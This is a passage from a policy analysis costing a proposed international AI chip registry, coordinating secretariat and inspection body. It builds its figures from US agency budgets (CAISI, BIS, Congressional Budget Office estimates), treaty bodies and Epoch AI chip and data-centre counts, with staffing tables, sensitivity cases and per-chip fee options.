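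National institutes can only partly check one another. An institute can test a foreign model that anyone can download or use online, and the US budget request for 2027 includes money for evaluating Chinese models. But an institute has no right to enter a foreign data centre, examine an unreleased foreign model or demand a list of another country's chips.

Governments may also distrust each other's findings. The Institute for Progress says part of CAISI's job is to represent American interests in international standards bodies. Chinese officials would have little reason to accept CAISI's count of China's chips, and American officials would be just as wary of a Chinese count of theirs. An international secretariat with staff from both countries would let each government see how the other's figures were recorded, though it would not remove that suspicion.

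Huang also argues for a central organisation because, when each country writes its own rules, developers can move to the place with the weakest ones, and some activities may escape regulation altogether. This is a good reason to have common rules, but states could write them at occasional conferences. A permanent body is more clearly needed when countries have to compare records continually.

Suppose a company in one country sells chips to a data centre in a second, which rents them to a customer in a third. Each government could keep an accurate record of its own part and still not know who is using the chips. Exchanging records directly would require 45 links among ten countries and 780 among 40, while a central log would require only one link per country.

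The UN's carbon log checked national carbon registries for inconsistencies. A similar log for chips could detect when two countries claimed the same chip or when an export had no matching import. Like any register, it would miss chips that a government deliberately left out.

This division of work would leave model testing with the national institutes and give the central body a narrow task that none of them can do alone. The central body would cost roughly $2.7 million a year, based on the carbon log's €1.3 million and the $1.25 million estimated earlier for a security post staffed around the clock. Split equally among ten governments, that would be about $270,000 each, close to the full cost of one professional post.

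## Official and expert cost estimates built up from tasks

Analysts can also estimate a budget by listing the tasks, estimating how many people each one needs, and multiplying the number of posts by the full cost per post. They then add the cost of software, outside contracts and equipment. Several recent US estimates of this kind cover work similar to a compute registry's, including tracking exported AI chips.

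Suppose a chip registry expects 3,000 disputed records a year and each takes half a day to settle. That is 1,500 days of work. One person works about 220 days a year, so the registry needs seven people, who cost $1.75 million at $250,000 per post. If each dispute takes a whole day, the registry needs 14 people and $3.5 million. Anyone who has run a help desk can challenge the half-day assumption directly, but a total borrowed from another body's budget is harder to challenge.

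### A testing centre for $26 million or $84 million

The Institute for Progress used this method to estimate the cost of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had about $15 million for fiscal 2026. It listed the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives the center, interviewed people at leading AI testing organisations, and compared its staffing estimates with those of similar bodies such as the British institute.

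The calculation starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. Multiplying this by 1.8 gives a full cost of about $350,000 per technical post. The multiplier comes from the accounts of CAISI's parent agency, whose internal operations cost 1.78 times its salaries. The institute then estimated the staff needed for four workstreams. The total is $52 million, or about 149 technical posts.

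The published total for a fully equipped center is $84 million a year. The table applies the institute's percentages to the $52 million, with one support post for every six technical posts.

| Part of the budget | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 |
| Developing tests and standards | 24.6 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running the tests | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | 10.2 |
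| **Four workstreams** | **52.0** |
| Support staff, one for every six technical posts | 8.7 |
| Other overhead, 10% of staff costs | 6.1 |
| Contracts and grants, 10% of staff costs and overhead | 6.7 |
| Compute, 8% of staff costs and overhead | 5.3 |
| **Calculated total** | **78.8** |

This total is about $5 million short of the published $84 million. The institute gives a range of one support post for every six to ten technical posts, and at one for every ten the total falls to about $74 million. Reaching $84 million would take roughly one for every four, so the institute probably assumed more support staff than its stated range allows.

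The estimate also uses the same salary for everyone, which, according to its footnotes, overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior engineers. Some overhead may be counted twice, because the 1.8 multiplier already covers much of it before the institute adds another 10%. Dropping that 10% would lower the estimate by $7–8 million.

The choice of tasks affects the estimate much more than these corrections do. The institute also estimated that a limited center would cost $26 million a year, close to the $27 million the White House requested for fiscal 2027. This center would still test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. But it would do little to help infrastructure companies share reports of AI-enabled attacks, and nothing to protect AI companies' secrets from theft.

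The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* gives a much higher estimate than the Institute for Progress. It proposes an enlarged CAISI with an operating budget of $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set it up. The federation wants the center to have its own high-security computing facilities, whereas the institute allows only about $5 million a year for compute and includes no separate set-up cost. Planners of a compute registry might face a similar choice between renting secure servers and building a protected site.

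### Ten officials to oversee chip tracking

The Congressional Budget Office estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress and takes no position on whether they should pass. In May 2026 it estimated the cost of the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks, audits or similar measures to detect diverted AI chips.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists four tasks for BIS, the US export control bureau: finishing the regulations, processing licence applications, finding exporters who lack a licence, and reporting to Congress. The budget office expects these to take the equivalent of ten full-time employees at an average of $240,000 each a year. The total is $12 million for 2026–2031, or about $2.4 million in a full year.

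A new international body would need more than that sum to do the same work. The $240,000 covers only pay and benefits, and the ten officials would join an agency that already has investigators, lawyers, offices and computers. The $12 million is the cost of adding a duty to BIS, much as the OPCW can add an inspection for far less than its average cost per inspection.

The bill would also impose costs on firms that make, sell or transfer AI chips but do not need a licence, because they would have to give BIS information when it asked. The budget office expects them to have the information already, so their costs should stay below $214 million a year, the threshold at which US law treats a duty on business as expensive. The actual cost could be far lower.

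The estimate may omit the largest cost. Under US law, the conditions of an export licence do not count as obligations on business, because nobody has a right to the licence. The budget office therefore left out what licensed exporters would spend on fitting trackers or auditing customers. If exporters shipped a million chips a year and spent $10 on each (both illustrative numbers), they would spend $10 million a year, about four times the government's cost.

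The Semiconductor Industry Association has warned that the required mechanisms are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible," according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman who opposes the bill. The association's members would have to pay for the mechanisms, so it has reason to stress the difficulties. But if the mechanisms do prove infeasible, the $12 million would pay officials to enforce a rule that companies could not follow.

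The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none in March 2026, before the cost estimate, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a statement from the office of the bill's sponsor, Rep. Bill Huizenga. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defence bill by November 2026. Eastland reports that the text changed little before congressional leaders agreed to keep it in the final defence bill, so the estimate probably still applies. The defence bill still has to pass, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

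### Hiring 25 experts and replacing old computers

H.R. 7003, the BIS STRENGTH Act, would let BIS hire up to 25 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them about as much as senior federal officials. The authority would last five years. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 7003, BIS Strategic Talent Recruitment to Enhance National Guardrails* (2026) estimates that each expert would cost about $390,000 a year, including benefits and operating expenses. At that rate, all 25 would cost about $9.75 million a year.

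| Fiscal year | Estimated spending ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 2026 | Under 0.5 |
| 2027 | 4 |
| 2028 | 10 |
| 2029 | 10 |
| 2030 | 10 |
| 2031 | 11 |
| Total | 45 |

The figure for 2027 is low because recruiting takes time. The budget office assumed that BIS would fill all 25 posts by the end of that year, and noted that the cost would be lower if it hired fewer people. Multiplying 25 posts by $390,000 and by six years gives $58.5 million, which is 30% too high. A new registry would also spend less than its full budget at first, but its founders would need to plan for the full amount from about the third year.

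A House committee approved H.R. 7003 by 42 votes to 2 on 22 April 2026. CongressDocket's *BIS STRENGTH Act* (2026) lists no later action, and the bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

On the same day, the committee approved a bill to modernise BIS's computer systems. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 4920, Bureau of Industry and Security Information Technology Modernization Act* (2026) puts the bill's cost at $99 million over 2026–2031. The bill authorises $25 million a year for four years, an amount its sponsors chose, and the budget office estimated only how quickly BIS would spend it. The $99 million is therefore not an estimate of what export control software would cost.

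### The budget of the US export control bureau

BIS controls exports of many goods besides AI chips. Congress funded 403 posts at the bureau in fiscal 2013 and 585 in fiscal 2024, according to GAO, the US government's audit office.

Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal 2026 (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026). For fiscal 2027, the bureau has requested $450 million and 1,077 posts (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*). A House committee included the full $450 million in its spending bill. The bill would let the bureau keep $180 million of that until it is spent, without the yearly budget deadline (U.S. House of Representatives, *H.R. 8845*, 2026).

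BIS does not have the increase yet. Current US government funding expires after 11 December 2026, and congressional leaders are negotiating an extension of about three months, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). Such extensions usually keep funding at the previous year's level.

Most of the new money would go to enforcement. In testimony to Congress, the head of the bureau asked to raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million, its posts from 299 to 669, and its officials abroad from 25 to 65 (Kessler, *FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). Congress had already given the unit less than the bureau requested for fiscal 2026, when the bureau sought $158 million for the defence-related part of enforcement alone (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, 2025).

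The cost per post varies widely among the requests and estimates for BIS and CAISI. Where no published average exists, the table divides the money by the number of posts.

| Staff | Posts | Cost per post | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials for the Chip Security Act | 10 | $240,000 | Pay and benefits |
| New engineers and technical experts at BIS | 38 | $308,000 | Requested increase |
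| Technical staff at a full CAISI | About 149 | $350,000 | Pay, benefits and running costs |
| Experts under H.R. 7003 | 25 | $390,000 | Senior pay, benefits and operating expenses |
| All of BIS, 2027 request | 1,077 | $418,000 | Everything in the bureau's budget |
| New enforcement agents and support specialists | 313 | About $485,000 | Requested increase |

The last row is derived from the figure of nearly $152 million in Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Agents are probably expensive because they need vehicles, equipment and training, and some would work abroad. A registry without investigators could avoid much of that cost. But all the figures for technical staff exceed the $200,000–300,000 estimated earlier for professional posts in Geneva or Vienna, so a registry that needs chip engineers should budget for them separately.

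The bureau's field checks also give a rough cost for following up a doubtful record. In fiscal 2025 it made 1,840 checks on exported goods in 73 countries, mostly after delivery, and officers posted abroad made about 88% of them, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. If 25 officers made that share, each made about 65 checks that year. At the enforcement unit's 2026 average of about $408,000 per post, each check cost roughly $6,300.

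The true cost is probably higher, since overseas posts cost more than average and staff in Washington help choose the targets. Even at twice the estimate, a visit would cost less than a tenth of the OPCW's average per inspection. The bureau's checks are simpler, and it can refuse future exports to a buyer who turns its officers away. An international registry could not do this unless its members agreed to refuse exports on its behalf.

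### Rebuilding the test-ban data centre's software

Software is harder to cost than staff because nobody knows at the start how much software a project will need. In 2014 Prescott and Harris, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, estimated the cost of rebuilding the programs that the test-ban commission's data centre uses to process seismic, ocean and infrasound readings. The first version was 16 years old, and piecemeal replacements had left duplicated code and outdated technology.

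They began with the number of lines of code in a similar US system. They expected the new system to replace about 80% of the existing software and to be 20–30% smaller, because it would drop duplicated or unused code. They used a commercial estimating program to convert the amount of code into hours of work, then multiplied the hours by Sandia's pay rates. They also added the development team's travel and purchase costs, which they estimated from experience with similar projects.

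To allow for uncertainty, Prescott and Harris gave the program a lowest, most likely and highest value for each important assumption. The program repeatedly drew random values from these ranges to produce a spread of possible totals. From these totals, they reported the cost that the project had an 80% chance of not exceeding.

That cost was $126.0 million in 2014 dollars if the commission had to pay for everything, or $44.9 million if it could share software with a fully funded US modernisation project. Inflation would raise both figures by roughly a third by 2025.

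The $81 million difference depends mostly on the assumption that the two systems would have 75% of their software in common. Nearly 85% of the commission's requirements matched US ones, which is some evidence for that assumption. The 80% confidence level applies within each scenario and does not account for the chance that the United States would cut or delay its own project. If that happened, the commission could have to pay an extra sum of more than half its current annual budget.

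Both figures also exclude the finished system's computers, software licences and maintenance. They assume that every team would work as productively as Sandia's and cost about the same. About 94% of the standalone cost was for building and delivering the system, a stage that would begin only after three years of design work had settled its structure.

The plan allowed eight years, from 2014 to the end of 2021, but the commission is still building the system. Money was tight from the beginning, so the planners spent less on early design than their method recommended and moved some of that work into the building stage. That may have contributed to the delay, because design changes usually take longer once programmers have started building.

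A chip registry's database would be much simpler than a system that must distinguish small explosions from earthquakes. GLEIF's purpose-built software for company identifiers originally cost $3.3 million, less than 3% of Sandia's standalone estimate. Software that interpreted location signals from millions of chips would be harder to build, and its designers would have no equivalent of the US code to measure first.

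### What these estimates leave out

Listing tasks makes an estimate easier to check, but people tend to list only the work they can foresee. They leave out political approval, for example. The Chip Security Act estimate assumes that BIS can finish its regulations and enforce them, but US policy on chip sales has changed repeatedly. An international registry would need many governments to agree to each new rule, and it would still have to pay its staff while it waited for them.

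Work can also be delayed inside an organisation. Sean Stein, head of the US China Business Council, which represents American companies, told NPR in August 2026 that some export licence applications had been waiting for more than a year, although BIS's policy is to decide within 90 days. Current and former employees said that Kessler was personally screening every application, according to WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026).

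Hiring more staff would not clear such a queue. If ten officers can each assess 40 applications a month but the head of the agency can review only 300, the agency decides 300 a month. Ten more officers would double the cost of assessment without increasing the number of decisions. A task-based estimate would miss this unless it also accounted for who has to approve each decision.

Staff may also leave or do other work. Former officials estimated that up to 50 skilled employees had left the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, in 18 months, according to *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), an article in the partisan outlet RedState that relays reports by CBS and The Atlantic. BIS agents had also served as bodyguards for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, usually three or four at a time. The department confirmed the temporary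 assignments and cited threats against him. This took away only about 2% of the bureau's agents, who number fewer than 200, but a small registry that lent out three of its 15 staff would lose a fifth of its capacity.

None of these estimates includes translation, because the US agencies work in English. They also don't set aside money for long disputes with foreign governments over whose records are correct. Both would be routine expenses for an international registry. The IPCC's editing in five languages, for example, costs about as much as three professional posts.

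People who estimate costs may also want a particular answer. The Institute for Progress is campaigning for a larger CAISI and calls $84 million an exceptional return on investment. Its figure is close to the British institute's £66 million, which suggests that it is reasonable, but they are close partly because the Institute for Progress looked at British staffing when it made its estimate. Kessler told Congress that his own enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". GAO found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan and had last assessed its bureau-wide staffing needs in 2016.

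Lutnick has argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines. The bureau imposed $108 million in civil penalties in fiscal 2025, but $95 million of that came from one company. Fines from so few cases could easily fall by 90% the next year, while salaries would stay the same.

The Congressional Budget Office has less reason to favour a high or low figure, although it relied on BIS for information about workload and pay. Governments considering a registry could likewise have an outside body estimate the cost. They could also ask how many hours the estimate allows for each task and compare them with the output of existing registries. For example, if a proposal allowed a day to check each new owner's identity, checking 10,000 owners would occupy about 45 staff for a year. A trial with 100 companies would show within weeks whether a day was too much.

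## A worked budget for a compute registry and coordinating body

On the assumptions below, a compute registry would cost about $17 million a year. A coordinating secretariat would bring the total to about $66 million, and on-site inspection would bring it to about $153 million. These are original estimates in 2025 prices. Some inputs come from published data and others are assumptions, and changing a single input can nearly halve the $153 million total or triple it.

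### Chips, sites and owners

The budget assumes 10 million new AI chips a year. The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million in total by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI's figures for January to September 2025 add up to 7.7 million chips, but they include too many of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip counts explains that the group first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million of these by the end of 2025, then switched to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its own count. Correcting for this leaves about 7 million chips in nine months, or 9.4 million a year. Most of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

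A register's workload should grow more slowly than the industry's computing power, because the workload depends on how many chips and owners the register records. Leaving out Amazon, companies sold 55% more chips in the third quarter of 2025 than in the first quarter of 2024, but those chips had more than four times the combined computing power.

Epoch AI has also mapped 99 AI data centres, with 15.7 gigawatts of power capacity for computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that these sites hold 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. At 46%, the unmapped sites would have about 18 gigawatts. They are probably smaller than the mapped ones, because the map often misses sites under 100 megawatts. If they average 50 megawatts, there are about 370 of them, which brings the total to nearly 470 sites. The budget rounds this up to 500, but the uncertainty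 about the map's coverage alone gives a range of about 180 to 830.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Users are much more numerous than owners, and some, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, rent nearly all of their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five leading AI developers together used computing power equal to 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world total in operation at about 16 million, so more than 60% served other users. A register of owners could therefore cover most compute with a handful of accounts, while a register of renters would need many more.

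### What remote checks can do in 2026

A registry has to send people more often if it can check less from a distance. Some remote checks already work. Modern AI chips can prove their identity with a secret key, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how a registry could use this to check a chip's location. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the authenticated reply. If the reply takes four milliseconds, the chip can be at most 600 kilometres away, because light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways. That is enough to show that a chip is in or near Malaysia rather than in Shanghai, but it doesn't show which building the chip is in or who is using it.

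The method depends on the key staying inside the chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key and then answer from somewhere else. They propose recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

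Location checks cover few AI chips so far. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that some AI cloud providers outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips they have and where those chips are. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, which is about 1% of the AI chips Nvidia had sold by late 2025.

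The technology could probably spread quickly if governments required it. The chip industry's trade association has called the tracking rules in the proposed Chip Security Act potentially infeasible. But according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could comply. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points out that some data centres are deliberately kept offline and suggests periodic on-site audits for them.

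Satellite images offer a separate check. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment, and 80% of its estimates are probably within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Suppose an owner declares 20,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which would need about 42 megawatts with their servers and networking. If the estimate from the cooling equipment is 80 megawatts, the true figure is probably between 57 and 112, so the site may have enough power for many undeclared chips and is worth a visit. The method fails for some buildings, including those of Amazon's standard design, which have no obvious cooling fans outside.

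Remote checks reveal little about what chips are computing. Cloud companies' billing records already show how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Software can recognise AI training from power and network use. It was 95% accurate in one set of tests, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Meters built into chips would be harder to fool, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four to become widespread, so they are unlikely to help much before the early 2030s.

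A chip kept offline and out of the records would escape all of these checks except perhaps the satellite images. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought into China computing power equal to 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's total. The budget therefore assumes two visits a year to each large site, though better remote checks might allow one.

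### Staff

The staffing model adds up the work at each level. It assumes that each person works 220 days a year.

| Work | Assumption | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| **Register** | | **30** |
| Checking owners' identities | 2,000 new owners a year, one day each | 9 |
| Settling disputed records | 3,000 a year, half a day each | 7 |
| Building and running the software | Small team of engineers | 6 |
| Watching for intruders | One position filled day and night | 5 |
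| Management, finance and law | | 3 |
| **Coordinating secretariat** | | **120** |
| Following up location alarms | 10,000 a year, half a day each | 23 |
| Common technical rules | | 17 |
| Meetings, languages and help for members | | 25 |
| Analysis and publications | | 25 |
| Law and decisions on access to data | | 10 |
| Management, recruitment, finance and computing | | 20 |
| **Inspection** | | **200** |
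| Inspectors | 10,000 days on site a year | 100 |
| Planning, analysis, training and equipment | One person for each inspector | 100 |

The register's posts are the easiest to defend because most are calculated from the number of cases and the time each one takes. The secretariat's posts are mostly based on judgements about how much members would want it to do. Its only calculated posts are the 23 for following up alarms, which assume that 10 million chips answer location checks and 0.1% of them raise an unexplained alarm in a year, giving 10,000 alarms.

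The number of inspectors comes from a simple formula:

inspectors = sites × visits per year × person-days per visit ÷ field days per inspector

Inspecting 500 sites twice a year, at ten person-days a visit (five people for two days, for example), takes 10,000 person-days a year. If each inspector spends 100 days a year on site and the rest of their 220 working days on travel, preparation, reports and training, the body needs 100 inspectors. The 100 days on site and the one support post per inspector are both assumptions.

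Each post costs between $350,000 and $410,000 a year. The lower figure is the Institute for Progress's estimate for technical staff at the US AI testing centre, and the higher one is the test-ban commission's 2025 budget divided by its number of staff.

### Software, security and equipment

The cost per post already covers ordinary offices, computers and some contracts, so the budget adds only specialised items. The estimates for these are rougher than those for staff.

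The register's software would cost $10 million to build, three times what the foundation that manages company identifiers paid for its own, because a confidential register needs stronger protection. If the software lasts five years, the build cost comes to $2 million a year, and maintenance would add $1 million. Another $2 million would pay for protected server rooms, staff screening and outside security tests, and $1 million would rent the servers that measure how long chips take to reply.

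The secretariat would need more secure communications with member governments. Inspection staff would need protected laptops, tools for reading chips' identities and a system for handling their findings. The budget includes $25,000 a year for this equipment for each of the 200 inspection staff.

| Yearly cost ($ million) | Register | With secretariat | With inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (30, 150 and 350 posts) | 10.5–12.3 | 52.5–61.5 | 122.5–143.5 |
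| Software | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Security | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Equipment | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| **Total** | **16.5–18.3** | **61.5–70.5** | **142.5–163.5** |
| **Total at $380,000 per post** | **17.4** | **66** | **153** |

If the specialised items cost twice as much, the register's total would rise by about a third, but the total with inspection would rise by only 13%. The smallest version of the body is therefore the most exposed to software cost overruns.

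### Ten years in three stages

The body could start as a register and add the other functions later. The next table uses $380,000 per post and allows time for recruitment at the start of each stage.

| Period | Work | Posts in each year | Cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–3 | Register | 15, 30, 30 | 47 |
| Years 4–6 | Register and secretariat | 90, 150, 150 | 175 |
| Years 7–10 | Register, secretariat and inspection | 250, 350, 350, 350 | 574 |
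| **Ten years** | | | **796** |

Inspection adds about $310 million, or 39% of the total, even though it starts only in the seventh year. Over the ten years, members would spend $168 million if they funded only the register, or $486 million if they added the secretariat but not inspection.

Members should fund the secretariat only after audits show that the register works. They could reasonably require that manufacturers have registered at least 90% of the AI chips they sold in the past year, and that auditors have checked 300 random entries against the actual chips and found no errors. As in the earlier example, a sample of that size would almost always expose an error rate of 1%. But a register with errors in only 0.1% of its entries would still fail about a quarter of the time, so the rules should allow a second sample. Auditors would also need manufacturers' sales records, because outside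 estimates of chip sales are too rough to distinguish 90% coverage from 70%.

Funding for a full inspection program should depend on a legal condition as well as a technical one. Members of the test-ban commission have spent decades preparing for inspections that no state can yet request. The registry's members could avoid this by waiting until states with at least three-quarters of the known large sites have accepted visits by treaty, and inspectors have completed trial visits to about 20 sites whose owners volunteered. The United States has more of the mapped sites than any other country, so the three-quarters threshold would be hard to meet without it.

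If members do not meet a condition, the body keeps its existing budget and continues its existing work. The years in the table are therefore the earliest dates for each stage.

Starting small saves almost half of the $1.53 billion it would cost to run all three functions at full strength for ten years, but members would go six years without inspections. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Anyone who thinks dangerous AI systems could arrive within a few years will find this schedule too slow. Members would in any case have to count the sites again before hiring inspectors.

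The $796 million also leaves out inflation. If prices rose by 3% a year, members would pay about $965 million in cash. If they froze the budget in cash terms, as members of several UN bodies have done, the registry would have to cut staff every year. It would also need a reserve against late payments, and four months of running costs would be about $6 million for the register alone, $22 million with the secretariat and $51 million with inspection. Members would pay this as each stage began, on top of the yearly budget.

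### Which assumptions matter most

The table below changes one assumption at a time and keeps the rest of the $153 million budget fixed.

| Assumption | Starting value | Cheaper case | Total ($ million) | Costlier case | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 500 | 250 | 115 | 1,000 | 229 |
| Visits to each site per year | 2 | 1 | 115 | 4 | 229 |
| Field days per inspector | 100 | 150 | 128 | 60 | 204 |
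| Smallest site inspected | Large sites only | Only the 99 mapped sites | 92 | Any group of more than 16 H100s | 457 |
| Chips raising unexplained alarms | 0.1% a year | 0.01% | 145 | 1% | 231 |
| Cost per post | $380,000 | $350,000 | 143 | $410,000 | 164 |

The size at which inspections begin affects the budget most. Nobody has counted small groups of AI chips, so this estimate is illustrative. If 5% of the world's operating compute were in groups averaging 80 H100s, there would be 10,000 such groups, and the body would need another 800 staff even if each visit took only two person-days. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed treaty uses this threshold but would move the chips into monitored facilities. That would leave fewer places to inspect, but owners would have to pay for the move.

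Setting the limit at 750 H100s, close to the one in the US rule on remote access, would cost much less. If a tenth of the world's compute were in sites averaging 1,600 H100s, there would be about 1,000 such sites. At four person-days a visit, inspecting them would raise the total to about $214 million.

Doubling either the number of sites or the number of visits raises the budget by $76 million, or about half. Members can't control how many data centres companies build, but they can choose how often to visit them. Belfield expects random audits to be enough. If 25 of the 500 sites were hiding chips, visiting 60 sites chosen at random would reach at least one of them about 96% of the time. A body that made only 60 visits a year would cost about $82 million in total. But if only one site was cheating, those visits would have a 12% chance of reaching it, and the inspectors would still have to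 find the hidden chips there.

Keeping one inspector at every site day and night would cost far more. It would take five people per site, or 2,500 for 500 sites. With one support post for each inspector, the total cost would be nearly $2 billion a year.

Unreliable technology also adds staff costs, even before anyone travels. If 1% of chips raised an unexplained alarm instead of 0.1%, the secretariat would need 227 people to handle them instead of 23. In practice, many alarms would share a cause, such as a failed network connection, and one person could clear thousands of them together. A pilot should measure the false alarm rate before members decide how many people to hire.

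Varying the cost per post changes the total by only 7% in either direction. Negotiators would therefore save much less by arguing over salaries than by agreeing on which sites to visit and how often.

### How the totals compare with other evidence

The register's $17.4 million budget is close to the $19.2 million that the foundation for company identifiers spent in 2025, and above the $12.1 million budget for the internet's central records. It is more than six times the $2.7 million estimated earlier for a central log that only compares national records. Most of the difference comes from checking owners and settling disputes, which national registries would do if the international body kept only a log. Governments that already had good national registers could reasonably choose the cheaper log.

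The secretariat looks expensive by comparison. Its 120 posts and extra equipment add nearly $49 million a year, while the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls among 42 states for an estimated C$5 million. A secretariat of Wassenaar's size would bring the register's total to only about $21 million. The larger secretariat would publish much more analysis and investigate thousands of alarms, but members could leave either task to their own agencies. A register with a secretariat would therefore plausibly cost $21–66 million, depending mostly on what members want the secretariat to do.

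The total with inspection is close to the test-ban commission's $139 million budget for 2025. This is weak evidence that the estimate is right, because one end of the range uses the commission's own cost per post and the body would have a similar number of staff (350, compared with the commission's 340 or so). At $250,000 per post, the middle of the range estimated earlier for professional staff in Geneva or Vienna, the total would fall to about $108 million.

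The cost per visit is a better test because it does not come from the test-ban commission's staff numbers. The 200 inspection posts cost $76 million and cover 1,000 visits, or $76,000 per visit. The chemical weapons inspectorate's verification budget is about €158,000 per industry inspection, although it also pays for other work. US export officers' checks cost perhaps $6,300 per shipment. A data centre visit would probably cost less than a chemical inspection, because inspectors would not need a chemical laboratory, but more than a shipment check, because confirming the identity of thousands of chips would take longer than confirming that a shipment had arrived.

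### A fee per chip

Members could recover the whole cost by charging manufacturers a flat fee when they register new chips. The next table shows the fee at two thresholds for what counts as an AI chip.

| Level | Yearly cost ($ million) | Fee if 10 million chips qualify | Fee if only chips at least as powerful as an H100 qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | 17.4 | $1.74 | $4 |
| With secretariat | 66 | $6.60 | $15 |
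| With inspection | 153 | $15.30 | $35 |

Only about 44% of the AI chips sold in the first nine months of 2025 were at least as powerful as an H100, although they provided about 70% of the computing power. Raising the registry's threshold to that level would save little, since its costs depend only loosely on how many records it keeps, and those costs would be spread over fewer chips. It would also exclude Huawei's main AI chips and nearly all of Amazon's and Google's from that period. Many governments would object to a register that covered mostly Nvidia's customers and left out the chips China makes for itself.

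A flat fee would be a larger share of the price of cheap chips. Epoch AI estimates that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, while Nvidia's B300 sells for about $43,000. A $15.30 fee would add almost 0.4% to the cost of a Trainium2 but less than 0.04% to that of a B300. Members could instead charge 0.1% of the price, or about $4 for a Trainium2 and $43 for a B300. If spending on chips stayed at its 2025 rate of roughly $176 billion a year, this would raise about $176 million a year, enough for all three levels.

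At that rate, the body would need no government subsidy, but its income would depend on chip sales, and it would collect nothing for the 20 million or more chips already sold. A mix of fees and assessed contributions would be safer, with the contributions covering at least the register's core work.

These sums are tiny compared with what companies spend on AI infrastructure. Epoch AI reports that US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. If US GDP is about $31 trillion, that is roughly $430 billion a year, and the full $153 million budget is less than 0.04% of it. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, $153 million would pay for about four megawatts of data centre. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,246 megawatts and would have cost about $47 billion at the same rate, so the ten-year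 budget is less than 2% of the cost of that one site.

### Costs left with companies and states

The body's budget could be much smaller than what companies spend to comply with its rules. If manufacturers and owners spent $10 per new chip on location checks, as in the earlier illustration, checking 10 million new chips a year would cost them $100 million annually. If owners filed 10,000 first reports, those would add perhaps $26 million.

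Companies already do some of this work for the United States. Its rule of November 2026 requires chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, The Vanguard USA reports. The rule can also delay sales, because factories now need a licence to transfer some advanced chips whose designers the US government has not approved or authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for such designers in Israel and elsewhere. An international registry that accepted the same reports would cost companies less than one with its own forms and definitions.

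Shutting down data centres for inspections could cost more than everything else combined. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking cost $26 billion per gigawatt. If this equipment lasts four years, shutting down a 100-megawatt site for a day wastes about $1.8 million of its value, more than 20 times what the body would spend on a visit. If every visit shut down a whole site for one day, visiting each of the world's large sites twice a year would cost owners about $1.2 billion, eight times the body's budget. Inspectors would therefore need to work while the chips are running, for instance by checking a few racks at a time. Companies would probably demand this before accepting any visits.

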